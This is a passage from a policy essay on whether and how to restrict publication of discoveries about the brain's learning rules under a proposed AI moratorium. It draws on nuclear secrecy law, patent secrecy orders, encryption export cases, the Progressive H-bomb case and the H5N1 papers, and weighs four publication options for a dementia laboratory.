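The members could reduce this risk by waiting to open the laboratory until outside researchers had shown that they could map a whole mouse brain at a reasonable cost and predict its activity using a model with fixed synapses. The laboratory would then start by scanning human brains and building models that can't learn. It would search for the learning rule only if those models matched the original brains over short periods. If they didn't, the members could stop before the staff had found the learning rule, the part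 most useful to AI developers.

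## Restricting publication of discoveries about how brains learn

A brain's learning rule would be much harder to confine than a human emulation. Copying an emulation over a 10-megabit connection could take 40 years, while copying a one-page learning rule of about 3,000 characters would take less than three thousandths of a second. A scientist could also memorise the rule and leave no trace.

A learning rule could also come from any of the thousands of neuroscientists who study synapses to understand memory, epilepsy or addiction. Restricting connectomes wouldn't prevent them from discovering one, since a connectome gives only indirect evidence of the rule.

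### A learning rule from the hippocampus

In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described one candidate, called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. They recorded cells in the hippocampus of mice running on a treadmill. Occasionally a cell produced a plateau potential, a rise in voltage that lasts much longer than a spike. Sometimes a single plateau was enough to make the cell fire whenever the mouse returned to the same place. The plateau had changed synapses that were active up to several seconds before or after it. Older rules usually require two cells to fire within a few hundredths of a second of each other.

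Later work by several of the same researchers suggests a rule of roughly this form:

Δ*w* = *P* · [*a*(*e*) · (*w*_max − *w*) − *b*(*e*) · *w*].

Here Δ*w* is the change in a synapse's strength *w*, which can't exceed *w*_max. *P* is 1 when the cell has a plateau and 0 otherwise, and *e* measures how close in time the synapse's activity was to the plateau. Both *a* and *b* increase with *e*. Weak synapses tend to become stronger, and strong ones can become weaker.

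AI developers would like networks that remember something after one example, and in 2025 Yujie Wu and Wolfgang Maass showed that a simplified version of this rule lets a simulated network do so for many patterns. But a language model can already use a fact it has read once in a prompt, so storing single facts quickly is not much of an advantage. To matter to a moratorium, the rule would also have to train networks with many layers, where the main difficulty is deciding which units to change. The formula doesn't solve this because it doesn't determine which cells have plateaus. The method would then have to add new memories without damaging old skills, and outperform backpropagation at large scale. No published result shows all of this. The rule itself has already been published, so no law could make it secret.

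A better learning rule may still exist. Scher and colleagues argue that one probably does, because people learn from much less data than AI systems need. But a rule that needs less data might need just as much computation, in which case a moratorium's FLOP thresholds would still work.

### Secret from the moment of discovery

The strictest legal model comes from nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or generating nuclear power. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that such information is "born classified", meaning that it becomes secret as soon as it exists, without any official's decision, even if the government neither paid for it nor owns it. Private inventors may generate Restricted Data but may not pass it to anyone without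 authorisation, and they could lose the right to keep their own results.

The first draft of the Act would have left basic science open and restricted only the related technical information. Congress abandoned this distinction because the line was too hard to draw. Drawing it would be even harder for a learning rule, because the equation that describes the biology is also the one an AI developer would program.

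The nuclear rules have since become milder. Under regulations from 1998, privately generated information counts as Restricted Data only if the energy secretary or deputy secretary personally decides so in writing. The first such decision, in 2001, covered a way of separating isotopes with lasers. A similar requirement would protect neuroscientists from breaking the law by sharing a result whose importance they hadn't noticed.

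### Patents, encryption and university research

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 depends on patent applications. Patent officials show defence agencies any application that might affect national security, and if an agency objects, the officials order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, a peacetime order lasts one year, but officials can keep renewing it. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, counts an average of 6,115 orders in force each year, with only about 15 new orders a year issued to private inventors.

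The Act would be a poor way to control learning rules. A pure equation may be too abstract to patent, and a university laboratory would often publish before it applied for a patent. American law lets inventors apply up to a year after they publish, so a secrecy order could arrive after other researchers had read the paper. Inventors also have little warning, because the current list of sensitive subjects is secret and the last one the public can read dates from 1971.

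Export controls offer another model. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a military item, and people needed a licence to send it abroad. Officials let the engineer Phil Karn export a book of encryption programs but not a disk of the same programs. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. These cases left some export controls in place, but a scientific paper that sets out a learning rule would have at least as good a claim to protection as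 a program.

American policy favours openness in university science. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It leaves those results unrestricted as far as possible, and requires classification if they must be controlled for national security. According to the LSU Health Sciences Center, university presidents had asked for this because they preferred formal classification to vaguer limits. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive contained a loophole, because it allows other restrictions where a statute provides for them. Congress could therefore still pass a law restricting publication of the brain's learning rules.

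Under this policy, a laboratory that agreed to let an agency hold back its papers might need a licence to discuss controlled results with its own foreign students. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Fundamental research is exempt, but Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains that research with limits on sharing its results does not qualify.

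### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the writer Howard Morland worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, using what he said were unclassified sources. The American magazine *The Progressive* sent his article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine decided to publish it anyway, and the government sued.

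Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he could not find some of the disputed article's ideas in public sources, and thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an important step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, and that nobody had noticed for about a year.

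He stopped publication because of what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, which people could later restore, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war. Supporters of an AI moratorium could argue the same way, but they would need to estimate how likely the disaster is. Otherwise the argument would justify suppressing almost any discovery that someone could connect to human extinction.

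The order failed within about six months. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then printed a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, explaining the secret. The government dropped the case, an appeals court cancelled the order, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether a law can make private ideas secret from the start.

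### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic, and which mutations health officials should look for. That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the groups' conclusions without the methods or the mutations.

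This compromise required a way to give the details only to scientists who needed them, and no such system existed. In January 2012 flu researchers paused related experiments for 60 days, but the pause eventually lasted about a year. In February experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March the advisory board reviewed revised papers, which made clear, among other things, that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board now voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his paper abroad. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

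The review began too late, because the teams had finished their experiments and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. The United States responded by requiring earlier reviews of some of the disease research it funds. Research on learning rules is harder to review early, because officials can list dangerous viruses in advance but can't list an equation that nobody has discovered yet.

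### What the draft treaties would require

Both draft treaties would go further than American law. *Article VIII* of the book-site draft and the matching clause in the MIRI draft agreement would ban teaching, publishing, or supervising Banned Research, or helping others collaborate on it, so a professor could break the rules by advising one student on such research. Controlled Research could continue, but national authorities would have to make it available to the treaty's research division.

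The MIRI draft agreement's narrower research clause would probably leave a learning rule like the one from the hippocampus legal unless officials expected it to bring a large advance in general-purpose AI. The book-site draft would let officials restrict the rule as soon as someone proposed using it to build AI.

Both the MIRI draft agreement and *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries and keeping them from spreading. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting the American government's instructions for handling classified information that ends up in the wrong place. At a university, officials would have to find out who had seen the result, ask them to keep quiet and collect the copies.

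The reporting channel could spread the discovery. Each country would share its reports with the treaty's research division, where every member country has a representative. If most of the world joined, a result known to ten people in one laboratory could reach more than a hundred governments. The first report on a newly discovered learning rule should therefore describe what the rule can do and leave out the rule itself. A few named reviewers could then examine the rule at the laboratory.

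Scientists also need a reason to report discoveries. Interviews might later expose a hidden discovery, but a team that expected to lose its project would be tempted to say nothing, or to publish before anyone could object. The agency could promise continued funding and credit for the discovery. Physicists used a similar arrangement in 1940, when a committee of American scientists began reviewing papers on nuclear fission. The committee sent sensitive papers to a small group of researchers, and the authors knew journals would eventually publish the papers under their original dates.

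### Four options for one laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory is studying why mice with a disease like Alzheimer's forget where they have been. The team discovers the learning rule that the disease disrupts. Out of curiosity, a student tries the rule in a small artificial network, which learns to recognise pictures from a hundredth of the usual number of examples. Ten people know about the result, including two foreign students and a doctor at a partner hospital.

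| | Who can read the result | Research on memory loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Everyone | Continues normally | AI developers get the rule at once |
| Review before publication | Reviewers, then usually everyone | Waits perhaps two months | A laboratory may not realise that it should submit the paper |
| Delayed release | Selected scientists until a set date | Continues with chosen partners | Someone may leak or rediscover the rule |
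| Classification | People with clearance | Largely stops outside approved sites | Lawsuits, leaks and rediscovery |

Without limits on publication, other teams could quickly check the student's result, which might well be a mistake or hold only in small networks. If the result was real, inspectors would learn of it at the same time as everyone else, and a secret AI project could start using it before the inspectors had changed any rules.

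Review would help only if the laboratory knew it had something to submit. Without the student's test, the paper would look like ordinary research on memory. An agency could require review of every paper on synaptic change, but reviewers would have to read thousands of papers to find very few dangerous ones. Requiring every laboratory to test its learning rules on artificial networks would be worse, because it would make neuroscientists do the AI research that the moratorium restricts. It would be better to require review when there is any evidence that a rule works as a general training method. The agency could do further tests at a secure site, such as the proposed international laboratory.

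Delay is most useful if the agency can use the time. If the learning rule cut the computation needed for training to a third, the agency could lower the monitoring threshold from 10²² FLOP to about 3 × 10²¹, which sixteen H100s would take more than two days to reach at full speed. If the rule cut it to a hundredth, the threshold would have to fall to 10²⁰ FLOP, which one high-end consumer graphics card could reach in about twelve days. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, even if publication were delayed another year.

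The most powerful learning rules would therefore be the most tempting to classify, and classifying them would do the most damage to this laboratory. The foreign students might never get clearance to read their own data, and the doctor could not tell colleagues which part of memory formation to treat. In the United States, the laboratory could argue that the order was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The government could not defend the order by citing a treaty, because American courts give the Constitution priority over treaties. But Nestor points out that people under secrecy orders have trouble getting such arguments heard in court.

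For most discoveries, a short review followed by publication seems the best of these options. If tests confirm a large saving, the agency could delay publication of the equation and the results on artificial networks but let the laboratory publish which cells and molecules the disease affects. Doctors could use much of this information without the equation. But other neuroscientists could not fully check the claim, and an expert might be able to reconstruct the rule from the biology.

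### The costs of secrecy and how long it might last

The World Health Organization estimated that 57 million people had dementia in 2021. Most promising results from mice never lead to a treatment, but if one did, delaying its publication by a year could delay treatment for patients by up to a year. An agency should count that possible delay as a harm of restricting a paper, even though nobody can calculate it in advance.

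Secrecy also prevents people from finding mistakes. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and chose heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. A moratorium might similarly leave a secret AI project pursuing a wrong idea, but it could also leave dementia researchers with an error that outsiders would have caught. The American bomb project suffered at least one significant delay because officials kept its scientists from sharing what they knew.

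How long a secret lasts depends on how many other people are looking for the same thing. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly invented an encryption method that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented independently and published in 1977. Around 1805 Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out a version of the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm now used throughout signal processing, but it became widely known only in 1965, after scientists looking for ways to detect nuclear tests rediscovered it, as Nestor notes.

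If *n* laboratories each have a chance *p* of finding a rule in any year, the chance that at least one finds it within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*).

The table uses invented values of *p* and a period of three years.

| Laboratories looking | *p* = 2% | *p* = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 46% |
| 30 | 84% | 97% |

A three-year delay would probably hold with five laboratories working on the problem, but not with thirty. The second column could represent what happens when others learn the discovery exists, since people search harder when they know there is something to find.

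Restricting publication can itself alert outsiders to an important discovery. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Readers could infer from the government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* that Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb was largely right. If a well-known memory laboratory suddenly withdrew a conference talk, its competitors would wonder whether it had found something important.

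An agency could make this less obvious by giving every reviewed paper the same 60-day wait, so an ordinary delay would reveal nothing. It could also let the laboratory keep publishing its less sensitive work on memory loss. People who knew the field well would still notice that the laboratory had published nothing about its main project for three years.
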